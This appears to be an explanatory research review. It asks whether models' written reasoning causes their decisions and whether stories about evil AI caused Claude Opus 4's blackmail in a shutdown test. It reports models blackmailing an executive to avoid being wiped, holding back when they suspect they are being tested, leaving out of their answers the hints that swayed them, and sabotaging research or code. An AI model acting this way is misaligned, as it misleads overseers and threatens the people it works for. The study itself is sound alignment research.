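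The low attack rates of the newer Anthropic models have the opposite problem, because these models may have held back when they suspected an alignment test. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in such a test in only 2% of runs. Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 considered this much more often and attacked far less. A low rate also doesn't always mean restraint. When Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 held back, they mostly cited practical obstacles in their reasoning, so they might attack more often if those obstacles were removed. The newer Anthropic models mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the exercise, but a model that suspected an alignment test would also write this.

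According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed to the improvement, while AISI can't rule out that the newer models were cautious because they recognized a test. Comparing the models can't separate these explanations, because the models differ in both training and awareness of being tested. Researchers would need to change one model's awareness without retraining it, either by varying the signs of a test in the prompt or by steering its activations, and see whether the attack rate changes.

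## Does a model's written reasoning cause its decision?

Before threatening the executive in the blackmail scenario, some models write sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". Such a sentence states a motive in plain English, and it could influence the decision because the model processes it while writing everything that follows. But a model already heading for blackmail might also write it because a justification fits the text at that point. Researchers call this post-hoc reasoning, and removing it would not change the decision.

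Researchers can test whether a model's written reasoning affects its decision by cutting the reasoning short, inserting an error into it, or having the model rewrite it from a chosen sentence onward. They can also plant a hint in the prompt and check whether the reasoning mentions it.

### Cutting the reasoning short

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested an assistant with 175 billion parameters on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They collected 100 samples of reasoning per question, mostly three to six sentences long. In one test, they cut each sample off after each sentence in turn and asked the assistant for an answer. In another, a second model rewrote one sentence to contain a mistake, and the assistant continued from there. For example, the original reasoning multiplied 30% by 24% to get 7.2%. When the second model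 changed 24% to 20%, the assistant calculated 6% and chose a wrong option.

The table gives results for four of the question sets. The second and third columns show roughly what share of answers changed, averaged over the points where the researchers intervened.

| Questions | Changed by cutting | Changed by a mistake | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra word problems | 44% | 52% | 28% | 43% |
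| Logic | 26% | 31% | 42% | 43% |
| 57 academic subjects | 12% | 21% | 68% | 71% |
| Easy school science | 2% | 7% | 96% | 96% |

The written reasoning caused many of the algebra answers but very few of the easy science answers. On the logic questions, it often changed the answer but hardly improved accuracy. Rows of dots in place of the reasoning did not help the model, and paraphrasing the reasoning did no harm, so the benefit came from the content of the text, not from extra computing time or a code hidden in its wording.

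On seven of the eight question sets, a 13-billion-parameter model more often changed its answer after reasoning than the 175-billion-parameter model did. Lanham and colleagues suspect that larger models rely less on the written reasoning because they can already answer without it. If a model can do that, cutting the reasoning cannot show whether the model ignored it or used it but had another way to reach the same answer.

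Inserting mistakes into a model's reasoning raises a different problem, because a model that keeps its answer may have ignored the mistake or noticed and corrected it. In *Agentic Critical Training* (2026), researchers gave an agent a plausible but wrong argument for one of two actions in a simulated household. The original model followed the argument 81.75% of the time, and after training to compare good and bad actions, it did so 28.25% of the time. The trained model still used its own reasoning, since its accuracy fell from 86.5% to 80.75% when it had to choose without any. Its resistance to the wrong argument therefore doesn't show that written reasoning had stopped affecting its decisions.

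### When the decision settles

Models trained to reason write much more before deciding than the assistant of 2023 did, and it may be that only part of this reasoning affects the decision. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b navigate a small maze, collecting a key to unlock a door. They interrupted its reasoning at many points and forced it to choose a move.

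In the median case, the forced move stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning, so the second half mostly made no difference to it. When the text announced a decision, the forced move had typically settled about 500 tokens earlier. The first half did affect the move. When the researchers transplanted partial reasoning from another decision, the forced move followed the transplanted text.

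Some decisions may form even earlier. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to predict whether a model would use a tool, and it was sometimes right before the model had written any reasoning. Steering the activations along the probe's direction reversed between 7% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model and the test. The reasoning then often justified the new decision, leaving out the steering that the researchers knew had helped cause it. But the text could still have contributed to the decision if steering changed what the model wrote and that changed what it did.

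### Does the reasoning mention a planted hint?

A hint test checks whether a model reports an influence that researchers already know about. The researcher asks a question with and without a hint toward a wrong answer, keeps the cases where the hint changed the answer, and looks for the hint in the reasoning. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues biased prompts in this way, for example with a pattern in the positions of the answers to earlier examples. According to Lanham and colleagues, the models followed the bias in their answers but gave other explanations in their reasoning.

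Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic repeated the test in 2025 on models trained to reason. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young then tested 12 open models on 498 questions. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the models acknowledged them in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

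DeepSeek-R1 now scored 74.8%, nearly twice the earlier figure. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, the model may have been updated, and the new judge accepted more answers as acknowledgment. The score also depends on how acknowledgment is judged. When the hint was a professor's opinion, one language-model judge found it acknowledged in 53.9% of cases, while a procedure that first searched for keywords found 97.3%. The judge had to decide whether the answer depended on the hint, and a keyword can appear even when the answer doesn't.

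Models also acknowledged some kinds of hint more often than others. They acknowledged a supposedly stolen answer key 79.4% of the time, but a claim that they had given the same answer before only 35.5% of the time. Users see even fewer of these acknowledgments, because models often leave the hint out of the final answer. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young found that in 55.4% of 10,506 cases where a hint influenced the model, the reasoning mentioned the hint and the answer did not, while the reverse happened in 0.5%.

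When a model's written reasoning doesn't mention a hint, the reasoning may still have affected the answer. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that a short text has to leave out many influences, so an explanation can be incomplete without being false. On three small models, the hint test labeled at least 80% of the explanations unfaithful. But replacing these explanations with dots often changed the answer, up to 60% of the time for one model and type of hint. They also used causal mediation to show that an unmentioned hint can change the reasoning, which then changes the answer.

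Their other argument is weaker. When they sampled the reasoning 16 times, the chance that at least one sample mentioned a professor's hint reached nearly 90% for one model. A model that mentioned the hint in 13% of samples would get the same result, since $1-0.87^{16}\approx0.89$, but a user who sees one explanation from it would see no mention of the hint 87% of the time. For hints in the form of metadata or black squares marking an answer, extra samples hardly raised the chance of a mention.

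Whether a model's reasoning discloses an influence is also separate from whether it helps people predict the model. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) examined models trained to reason more briefly. These models acknowledged biasing factors about as often as before, but in most cases their reasoning became less useful for predicting their answers to related questions.

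### Resampling from a chosen sentence

Researchers can't use a hint test to study a wish to survive, because they can't plant the wish the way they plant a hint. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (*Thought Branches*, 2025) instead tested the sentences in which models stated such a wish. They ran the blackmail scenario on four open reasoning models and, from each, collected 20 pieces of reasoning that led to blackmail.

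The obvious test is to delete or replace one sentence and let the model continue, but this can mislead because the model may ignore a replacement it would not have written itself. When Macar and colleagues inserted expressions of doubt or ethical concern that were handwritten or taken from other reasoning, the model's blackmail rate barely changed. About a quarter of these insertions had no visible effect even on the next few lines. When the researchers instead sampled many continuations from the model and picked one with the meaning they wanted, only 11% had no visible effect, and for some kinds of sentence blackmail fell by as much as 100%.

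The model may also write the deleted idea again a few sentences later. A single deletion then seems to have no effect because the idea is still in the reasoning.

Resampling avoids unnatural text by having the model write the replacements itself. For each sentence, the researchers kept all the text before it and had the model write the rest 100 times. Another model sorted each result into one of six outcomes, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail. The researchers then compared the outcomes that followed the original sentence with those that followed when the model wrote something different in its place.

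Resampled runs share all the text before the resampling point and differ only in the words the model randomly chooses after it. Earlier reasoning therefore can't distort this comparison, as it could when runs were compared by whether Claude Opus 4 said it was being tested.

To deal with repeated ideas, Macar and colleagues measured a sentence's resilience, the number of times they had to resample before its content stopped coming back:

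1. They resample from the sentence's position.
2. They find the sentence in the new text that is closest in meaning to the original.
3. If the two are similar enough, they move to that sentence and resample again from there.
4. They stop when nothing similar appears, and count the rounds.

Sentences about self-preservation had the lowest resilience in all four models, disappearing after about one to four rounds. The researchers then calculated what they call counterfactual++ importance. It uses only the runs in which the sentence's content is absent at the original position and never returns. If $p(a)$ is the share of those runs that end in outcome $a$, and $q(a)$ is the share when the sentence is present, the importance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

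$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_a p(a)\ln\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}.$$

KL divergence is zero when the two sets of outcomes are identical and grows as they differ more. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If there were only two outcomes, a change in the blackmail rate from 50% to 53% would give about 0.002 nats, and a change from 50% to 80% about 0.19. Because it is never negative, KL divergence does not show whether a sentence made blackmail more or less likely.

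Self-preservation sentences scored about 0.001 to 0.003. For a blackmail rate near 50%, that is a change of two to four percentage points, too small to detect for any one sentence with 100 runs. Inserting extra self-preservation sentences also had almost no effect. Planning sentences, such as a proposal to send an email threatening to reveal the affair, mattered more. All types of sentence looked about equally important without the correction for repeated ideas.

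The way the effect is measured partly explains the higher score for planning. The measure selects runs in which a blackmail plan never appears, and such runs will seldom end in blackmail, so a large difference is almost guaranteed. If anything, the same selection should have exaggerated the effect of self-preservation sentences, which makes their low score more convincing.

### Can a motive act without its sentence?

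Macar and colleagues call this a null finding and do not treat it as proof that self-preservation played no part. They removed only statements about survival. Every resampled run still began with emails about the plan to wipe the AI at five o'clock, and those emails could have produced the motive whether or not it appeared in the written reasoning.

The self-preservation motive may also be present in sentences with other labels. For example, a plan to threaten the executive unless he cancels the wipe is a plan to survive. The labeling instructions partly guard against this by putting any plan that stresses self-preservation in the self-preservation category, but a plan can serve that goal without stressing it.

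Another experiment in *Thought Branches* shows how an influence can work without depending on any one sentence. The researchers took 40 questions on which a hint often changed a small DeepSeek model's answer. For each, they chose a piece of reasoning that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint and gave the model the question with the first sentence of that reasoning, then the first two, and so on, sampling 100 answers each time.

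The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually as the researchers added sentences of the reasoning. Some rise was inevitable, because they had chosen reasoning that ended in the hinted answer, but if a single sentence were responsible for the whole influence, the share should have jumped suddenly. The word "Wait", which often introduces a change of mind, also appeared 30% less frequently in hinted reasoning. The hint seems to have nudged many small choices about which facts to recall and whether to reconsider. A concern for survival could do the same in the blackmail scenario, in which case removing the sentences that state it would leave most of its effect in place.

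The blackmail result is therefore good evidence that the declaration does not cause the decision, but much weaker evidence that the motive does not. To test the motive, researchers would have to change the threat in the prompt, or the activations that represent it, without restricting what the model writes.

### Training models to report what influenced them

Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, used counterfactual tests to teach models to report influences accurately. They asked a model a question along with information that pointed to an answer, such as a user's suggestion, then asked it four more times without the information. If the model gave the suggested answer with the information but at most once without it, they labeled the information influential. If the model gave that answer at least three times without the information, or did not give it even with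 the information, they labeled the information not influential. They dropped the cases in between.

The model had to end each answer with a line naming the information it had relied on, or "none". For training, the researchers kept the model's reasoning and answer, correcting only this line to match the label. Their method, CREDIT, therefore needs no human judgment about why the model gave its answer.

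Each model's score is its balanced accuracy, the average of how often it reports an influence when there was one and how often it reports no influence when there was none. Guessing gives 0.50. The table shows some results on 1,708 questions with user suggestions.

| Model | Admits influence when there was some | Claims influence when there was none | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% | 0.53 |
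| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% | 0.66 |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 17% | 4% | 0.56 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10% | 2% | 0.54 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 6% | 1% | 0.53 |
| Qwen3-8B with CREDIT | 68% | 10% | 0.79 |
| Qwen3-14B with CREDIT | 74% | 12% | 0.81 |

Three small models trained with CREDIT scored 0.79 to 0.81. The eleven frontier models, which did not have this training, scored between 0.50 and 0.66. Nine of the eleven reported influence in at most 31% of the cases where it occurred.

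However, a simple rule that reports influence whenever the answer matches the suggestion does about as well, scoring 0.76 to 0.89, because models rarely give a suggested wrong answer unless the suggestion swayed them. The fairer test uses only answers that match the suggestion, where this rule is useless. On that test, the trained models scored 0.69 to 0.75, still above the frontier models' 0.50 to 0.66 but by a smaller margin.

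Zhou and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B to acknowledge influence in its reasoning instead. On a smaller test set, the reasoning reached 0.74, while the final line stayed at 0.50. Even when the model made a correct statement in its reasoning, it did not repeat it to the user.

The trained models could have learned which questions they tend to be unsure about and guessed that a suggestion affected their answers to those, without observing their own workings. Zhou and colleagues don't claim that the models introspect. The training also had uneven results. A model trained only on user suggestions became worse at reporting the influence of search results, and even training on four types of information barely improved reporting on notes in the system prompt. The labels depend on removing something from the prompt, so this method can't directly teach a model to report a value it learned in training.

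### Text the model did not write

Tests that edit the reasoning assume that the model treats the new text as its own. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, found that this is mostly true of four open models. Without a warning that someone might have changed their reasoning, the models detected changes no better than chance, and with the warning they usually did only slightly better. On many questions they failed to notice that the second half of their reasoning was missing. They found an irrelevant inserted sentence much more easily, which is a problem for tests that use clumsy edits.

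More capable models are more likely to notice inserted text. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested models on harmless preferences, such as whether they like independent or blockbuster games more. For questions a model answered consistently, they inserted text arguing for the opposite choice. Claude Opus 4.5 rarely objected to this text unless asked. When asked afterward, it recognized 9% to 35% of the inserted texts as not its own, depending on where they appeared, and never disowned text it had written. With more helpful prompting, it identified 95% of inserted reasoning.

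A model can also reject inserted text without recognizing it as foreign. After reading reasoning that opposed its preference, Opus 4.5 returned to its original choice 48.6% of the time, and in about half of those cases it still said the text was its own. Style differences mainly affected whether models recognized the text as foreign, while conflict with their preferences mainly affected whether they rejected it. If an inserted argument does not change a decision, the model may have rejected that argument even though it normally acts on its own reasoning.

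Resampling largely avoids this problem because the model writes the replacement text itself. But it requires restarting the model partway through its reasoning, which the developers of leading closed models generally don't allow outsiders to do. In the tests on Opus 4.5, the inserted "reasoning" was part of the visible reply, so the model might respond differently to changes in its real reasoning. Recent models also solve more problems without visible reasoning, and tests that edit or resample text cannot test reasoning that a model doesn't write down.

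## Did stories about evil AI cause Claude's blackmail?

Claude Opus 4 blackmailed a fictional executive who planned to shut it down. In May 2026 Anthropic wrote on X that it believed the original source of this behavior was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". Anthropic added that its post-training at the time had made the behavior neither worse nor better, according to the fuller quotation in Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*.

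Taken literally, the claim that stories about evil AI caused Claude's blackmail is a counterfactual one, implying that a Claude trained without those stories would have blackmailed less often. Anthropic's published experiments don't include such a model, so the claim depends on experiments that changed other things.

### What Anthropic claimed, and where

Most of the evidence is in a technical post by Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), *Teaching Claude Why*. They considered three explanations:

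- The training meant to make Claude helpful and harmless was rewarding the behavior by accident.
- The behavior was an unintended side effect of other training, such as training for capabilities.
- Safety training had gaps, and in situations it did not cover, Claude fell back on habits from pretraining.

They now think the gaps are largely responsible. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of chat conversations without tools, but in the blackmail scenario the model runs an email account on its own. They suggest that in such an unfamiliar setting, Claude treats the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and does what pretraining led it to expect of an AI in that position. They write that the model "most likely" learned these expectations from science fiction, which is the only point where evil AI enters their argument.

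Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter post for the general public, considers only two explanations, misaligned rewards and a pretraining habit that post-training failed to discourage. It favors the second and does not mention text about evil AI. The statement on X made the strongest claim of the three because it named such text as the original source, while the technical post describes this as a probable detail.

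Press coverage mostly followed the statement on X. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) reported that the company had "traced" the behavior to science fiction, but doubted that the explanation was complete. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) quoted the more careful sentence from the technical post, but its headline was less careful. Elon Musk asked whether it was "Yud's fault", meaning Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could threaten humanity. Musk then added "Maybe me too", which became the title of Rogelberg's *Maybe me too* (2026).

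### Evidence for a gap in safety training

Anthropic tested whether post-training had encouraged the blackmail by running a scaled-down version of that training on a smaller model, using mainly alignment data. Misalignment fell slightly and then leveled off early in training. It should have risen if the rewards had favored blackmail, so this is good evidence that post-training did not accidentally reward it.

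The case against capability training as the cause is weaker. Kutasov and colleagues reject this explanation because alignment kept improving during reinforcement learning. But they ran that reinforcement learning only on environments that target harmlessness. If learning to finish difficult coding tasks made a model ruthless, for instance, these runs would not have revealed it.

Another experiment tested whether safety training had covered too narrow a range of settings. The researchers took ordinary training conversations that contained a harmful request, added definitions of tools the model didn't need, and made the system prompts longer and more varied. They left the users' messages unchanged. When they mixed these conversations into the training, the model improved faster on scenarios like the blackmail one. The effect was small but significant, which supports the idea that the range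 had been too narrow. Because the researchers changed the tools and the system prompts together, they can't tell which helped.

They also varied the AI's name in a scenario about sabotaging cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI had a randomly chosen name than when it was called Claude, although the rate was still quite high under the name Claude. Safety training therefore seems to have linked good behavior partly to the character of Claude. Consistent with this, they also found that models trained on documents about Claude's values gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think.

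The name experiment changes the prompt, so it can show what weakens the safety training but not what shapes the model's behavior when that happens. A model that stopped acting as Claude might play an evil computer from a film, a ruthless employee, or whatever character best fits the emails.

### Changing what the model expects of an AI

Kutasov and colleagues tested the role of pretraining more directly by adding to it. They trained a base model on 14 million tokens of fictional stories in which an AI acts in line with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how it wants Claude to think and behave. They then fine-tuned the model on generic chat transcripts. They gave a second model the same fine-tuning but did not train it on the stories. The model trained on the stories was significantly less misaligned, even though the stories were not specifically about blackmail.

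The effect grew with more data. A large set of documents about the constitution, with an emphasis on positive stories, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a related experiment, the rate was still falling when the documents reached 350 million tokens.

This is a real intervention with a large effect, but it has no control that isolates the subject of the stories. The comparison model skipped the additional training instead of being trained on an equal number of stories about admirable people, or about nothing in particular. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know which features of the stories matter. They wrote about 12,000 stories showing an AI with good "mental health", able to set boundaries and stay calm in hard conversations, and they think this helped. They also think any stories about kind and ethical AI might have been enough.

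Another team's results suggest that training a model on documents about a well-behaved AI doesn't always have the effect Anthropic found. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b on documents about a constitution, then fine-tuned it and used reinforcement learning to reward it for following the constitution. None of their three versions of the constitution made the model less likely to take harmful actions in tests of this type, and two made it somewhat more likely. However, their constitutions were unusual, with rules about preferring certain cheeses and favoring America, and they trained only one model on each.

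### Changing how the model reasons about dilemmas

The most effective remedy in the technical post did not involve stories. Kutasov and colleagues first generated thousands of scenarios similar to the test and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on the responses in which the model did not misbehave, but this worked surprisingly badly.

They then generated new responses to the same kind of scenario with an added instruction, for example to think carefully about the role of AI agents and to oppose deception. They removed the instruction before training. The model behaved well in both sets of responses, but in the new set it also reasoned about its values. The table gives the misalignment rate averaged over three scenarios, which involve blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

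| Added training data | Tokens | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Good behavior in similar scenarios | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with better ethical reasoning | 30 million | About 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

In the last dataset, the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. One user, who protects a power grid against hackers, asks whether automatic defenses should be allowed to act without human approval more often. The AI in these conversations never has to decide whether to break a rule, yet the dataset did as well as one 28 times its size. Most of the benefit came from a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better. Without that step, misalignment was 19%, barely below the starting point.

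The difference between 15% and 3% is the best-controlled result here, because the scenarios and outcomes were similar and mainly the reasoning differed. It shows that good reasons in the training data can matter more than good actions. But it concerns how to repair the model, while Anthropic's statement on X was about what had gone wrong.

### From remedy to cause

Simon Lermen made this objection on the forum LessWrong in *Anthropic’s focus on hyperstition*. Hyperstition here means the idea that writing about misaligned AI helps create it. Lermen accepts that pretraining influences behavior, but points out that Anthropic blamed one kind of text, and that the company's best remedy was practice at ethical reasoning, not better stories about AI.

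Anthropic measured the effect of adding positive stories, while the claim on X is about removing text about evil AI. As explained earlier, the effect of removing documents can't be inferred from the effect of adding them, and here the documents also differ. If the success of positive stories showed that evil stories had caused the blackmail, then by the same logic the success of the advice dataset would show that too little practice at giving advice had caused it. At most one of these can be the original source, so the inference is unsound.

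Lermen gives two other explanations that fit the data equally well. Claude may have learned from the many stories in which people blackmail people, and cast itself as an employee desperate to keep a job. Or reinforcement learning may have given it a weak drive for power, and blackmail looked like a way to gain it. In either case, training on many positive stories could have overwhelmed the tendency.

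The scenario may also explain much of the behavior. Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* states that the researchers deliberately left the models no other way to achieve their goals, and that models preferred ethical means when these were available. Willison (2026) quotes a member of the company's alignment team, who told the writer Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the exercise was meant to produce results "visceral enough to land with people". A model that is good at continuing stories might therefore use the affair for blackmail even if it had never read a story about a rebellious computer.

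The model's own words don't show whether stories about evil AI caused the blackmail. In a typical example from the technical post, the blackmailing model's reasoning is that a shutdown would end its ability to serve American interests, the goal its prompt had assigned. A loyal spy could reason the same way. Sentences about self-preservation also had little effect on the decision in other models, as the resampling experiments showed.

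### What the remedies do show

One commenter on Lermen's post replied that the critics were mixing up two questions, why Claude blackmailed and how to stop it. The advice dataset shows that targeted training can override a habit from pretraining, which is unsurprising and is little evidence of where the habit came from. The experiment with stories is more informative because it shows that changing a model's expectations of AI before chat training affects its behavior afterward. If positive expectations can have this effect, negative ones plausibly can too.

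This reply seems right as far as it goes. A mechanism that doesn't work at all couldn't have caused the blackmail, and the experiment could have shown that expectations of this kind don't survive post-training. But a result supports one explanation over another only if it was more likely under that explanation. For an explanation $h$ and a result $r$,

$$P(h\mid r)\propto P(r\mid h)\,P(h).$$

Suppose, for simplicity, that the blackmail had one of three causes, equally likely before any experiment: text about evil AI, stories of human blackmail, or a drive from reinforcement learning. If positive stories would reduce blackmail with probability 0.9 under the first cause, 0.8 under the second and 0.7 under the third, then seeing the reduction raises the probability of the evil-AI explanation only from 33% to 37.5%. If removing the evil-AI text would reduce blackmail with probability 0.8 if that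 text was the cause and 0.1 otherwise, then seeing that reduction would raise the probability from 33% to 80%. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how an experiment can be strong evidence that a remedy works while providing almost no evidence about the cause.

The closest existing experiment is the filtering in *Alignment Pretraining*. However, the filter removed far more than stories about evil AI, and only 4 points of its effect remained after post-training.

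### Do pretraining habits come back?

Anthropic's explanation also depends on habits from pretraining surviving later training or returning after it. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) provides some support for this. It reports experiments on two versions of the open model Qwen3-32B that other researchers had already trained to behave well in scenarios like the blackmail one. After further training on harmless data unrelated to that behavior, misalignment in both versions rose back toward the level of the base model. It rose less in the version that had also been trained on documents about its intended values. Each result comes from a single training run.

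One would expect this if safety training hides older habits without removing them. But the rate would return to the same level whatever text had produced the behavior, so the result supports a pretraining origin but doesn't show that stories about AI were the source.

Anthropic's own improvements were more durable. Kutasov and colleagues prepared four versions of a small Claude model, three of them trained on documents about the constitution, and gave all four the same reinforcement learning for harmlessness. The versions that were better aligned at the start remained so throughout.

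Khursheed and colleagues suggest that the improvements lasted because this training never rewarded the opposite behavior. In their own experiment, by contrast, they rewarded gpt-oss-20b for answering harmful requests rewritten as math problems. The share of these requests that it answered harmfully rose from 8% to 82% in 60 steps. Versions trained on a constitution had reached 60% by then, but they had caught up after 120 steps. Before 92% of their harmful answers, these versions argued in their reasoning that their rules did not apply, for example because a homemade blade is "just a small weapon". Whether the constitution had given reasons for its rules made little difference.

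That last result doesn't necessarily contradict Anthropic's finding about reasons, because Anthropic improved the reasoning in the example responses, while Khursheed and colleagues varied the justification in the constitution. Kutasov and colleagues also don't claim that their methods would withstand rewards for bad behavior. Whether expectations from science fiction could have survived in Claude 4 therefore depends on what its capability training rewarded, which outsiders don't know.

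### Models that may have read about the test

According to Anthropic, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the evaluation, meaning it never blackmailed. This does not confirm the explanation, because several things changed between the models. Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 were trained on scenarios similar to the test, while Opus 4.5 was not. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Opus 4.5 did.

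Results from newer models are also harder to interpret because their training data may include the blackmail study, articles about it and the debate over its cause. A perfect score could mean that a model has learned not to blackmail people or that it recognizes the scenario. Kutasov and colleagues ran most of their experiments on Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 because both had finished pretraining before the study came out.

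A perfect score also does not mean the wider problem is gone. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, by Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, describes four other failures in leading models acting as agents, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

### The missing experiment

To test the claim on X, researchers would have to remove the text about evil AI from one model's pretraining data and comparable text about human coercion from another's, then give both the same post-training. Two more models would make the results much easier to interpret. One would keep both kinds of text, and the other would lose both, in case either kind is enough by itself. The possible explanations predict different changes in the blackmail rate, compared with the model that keeps everything:

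| Source of the blackmail | Evil-AI text removed | Human-coercion text removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text about evil AI | Falls | No change | Falls |
| Text about human coercion | No change | Falls | Falls |
| Either one is enough | No change | No change | Falls |
| Neither | No change | No change | No change |

If both kinds contributed but neither was enough alone, the rate would fall in all three models, probably most in the last. If it fell in none of them, the remaining possible causes would be the scenario, post-training and a general ability to continue stories. Rewriting the emails or changing the capability training could then distinguish between these causes.

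The two removals are hard to make comparable because stories of people threatening people are surely far more common than stories of AI doing so. If the researchers removed equal amounts, they might delete nearly all of the AI text but only a small fraction of the human text, and the model could still learn the same behavior from what remained. If they removed all of both, they would lose much of history, crime reporting and fiction, and the model might get worse at understanding people in general. They would probably need to run the experiment both ways, each time with a control model whose training data had the same amount of text removed at random.

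The AI filter would also have to be narrower than the one in *Alignment Pretraining*, leaving in neutral and favorable writing about AI so that the model still learns what an AI assistant is. All the text should date from before the blackmail study. The post-training should resemble Claude 4's, with safety data limited to chat, since Anthropic's explanation predicts blackmail only in situations that such training doesn't cover. The example answers used in post-training should not come from a model that had read the removed text, because a model can pick up traits from another model's answers.

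Training each model four times with different random seeds would be enough for a permutation test to reach a p-value of 1/70 (about 0.014). One run in *Alignment Pretraining* cost \$35,000, so the sixteen main runs would cost \$560,000, not counting control models. But a model the size of that paper's might not be able to follow the emails well enough to blackmail anyone. If each run cost as much as the largest Olmo 3 model, the sixteen runs would cost \$44 million.

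A version that takes less compute could start from one finished base model and add the two kinds of text during midtraining. This would show which kind is better at teaching a model to blackmail, but not which kind taught Claude, because the base model would already have been trained on both.
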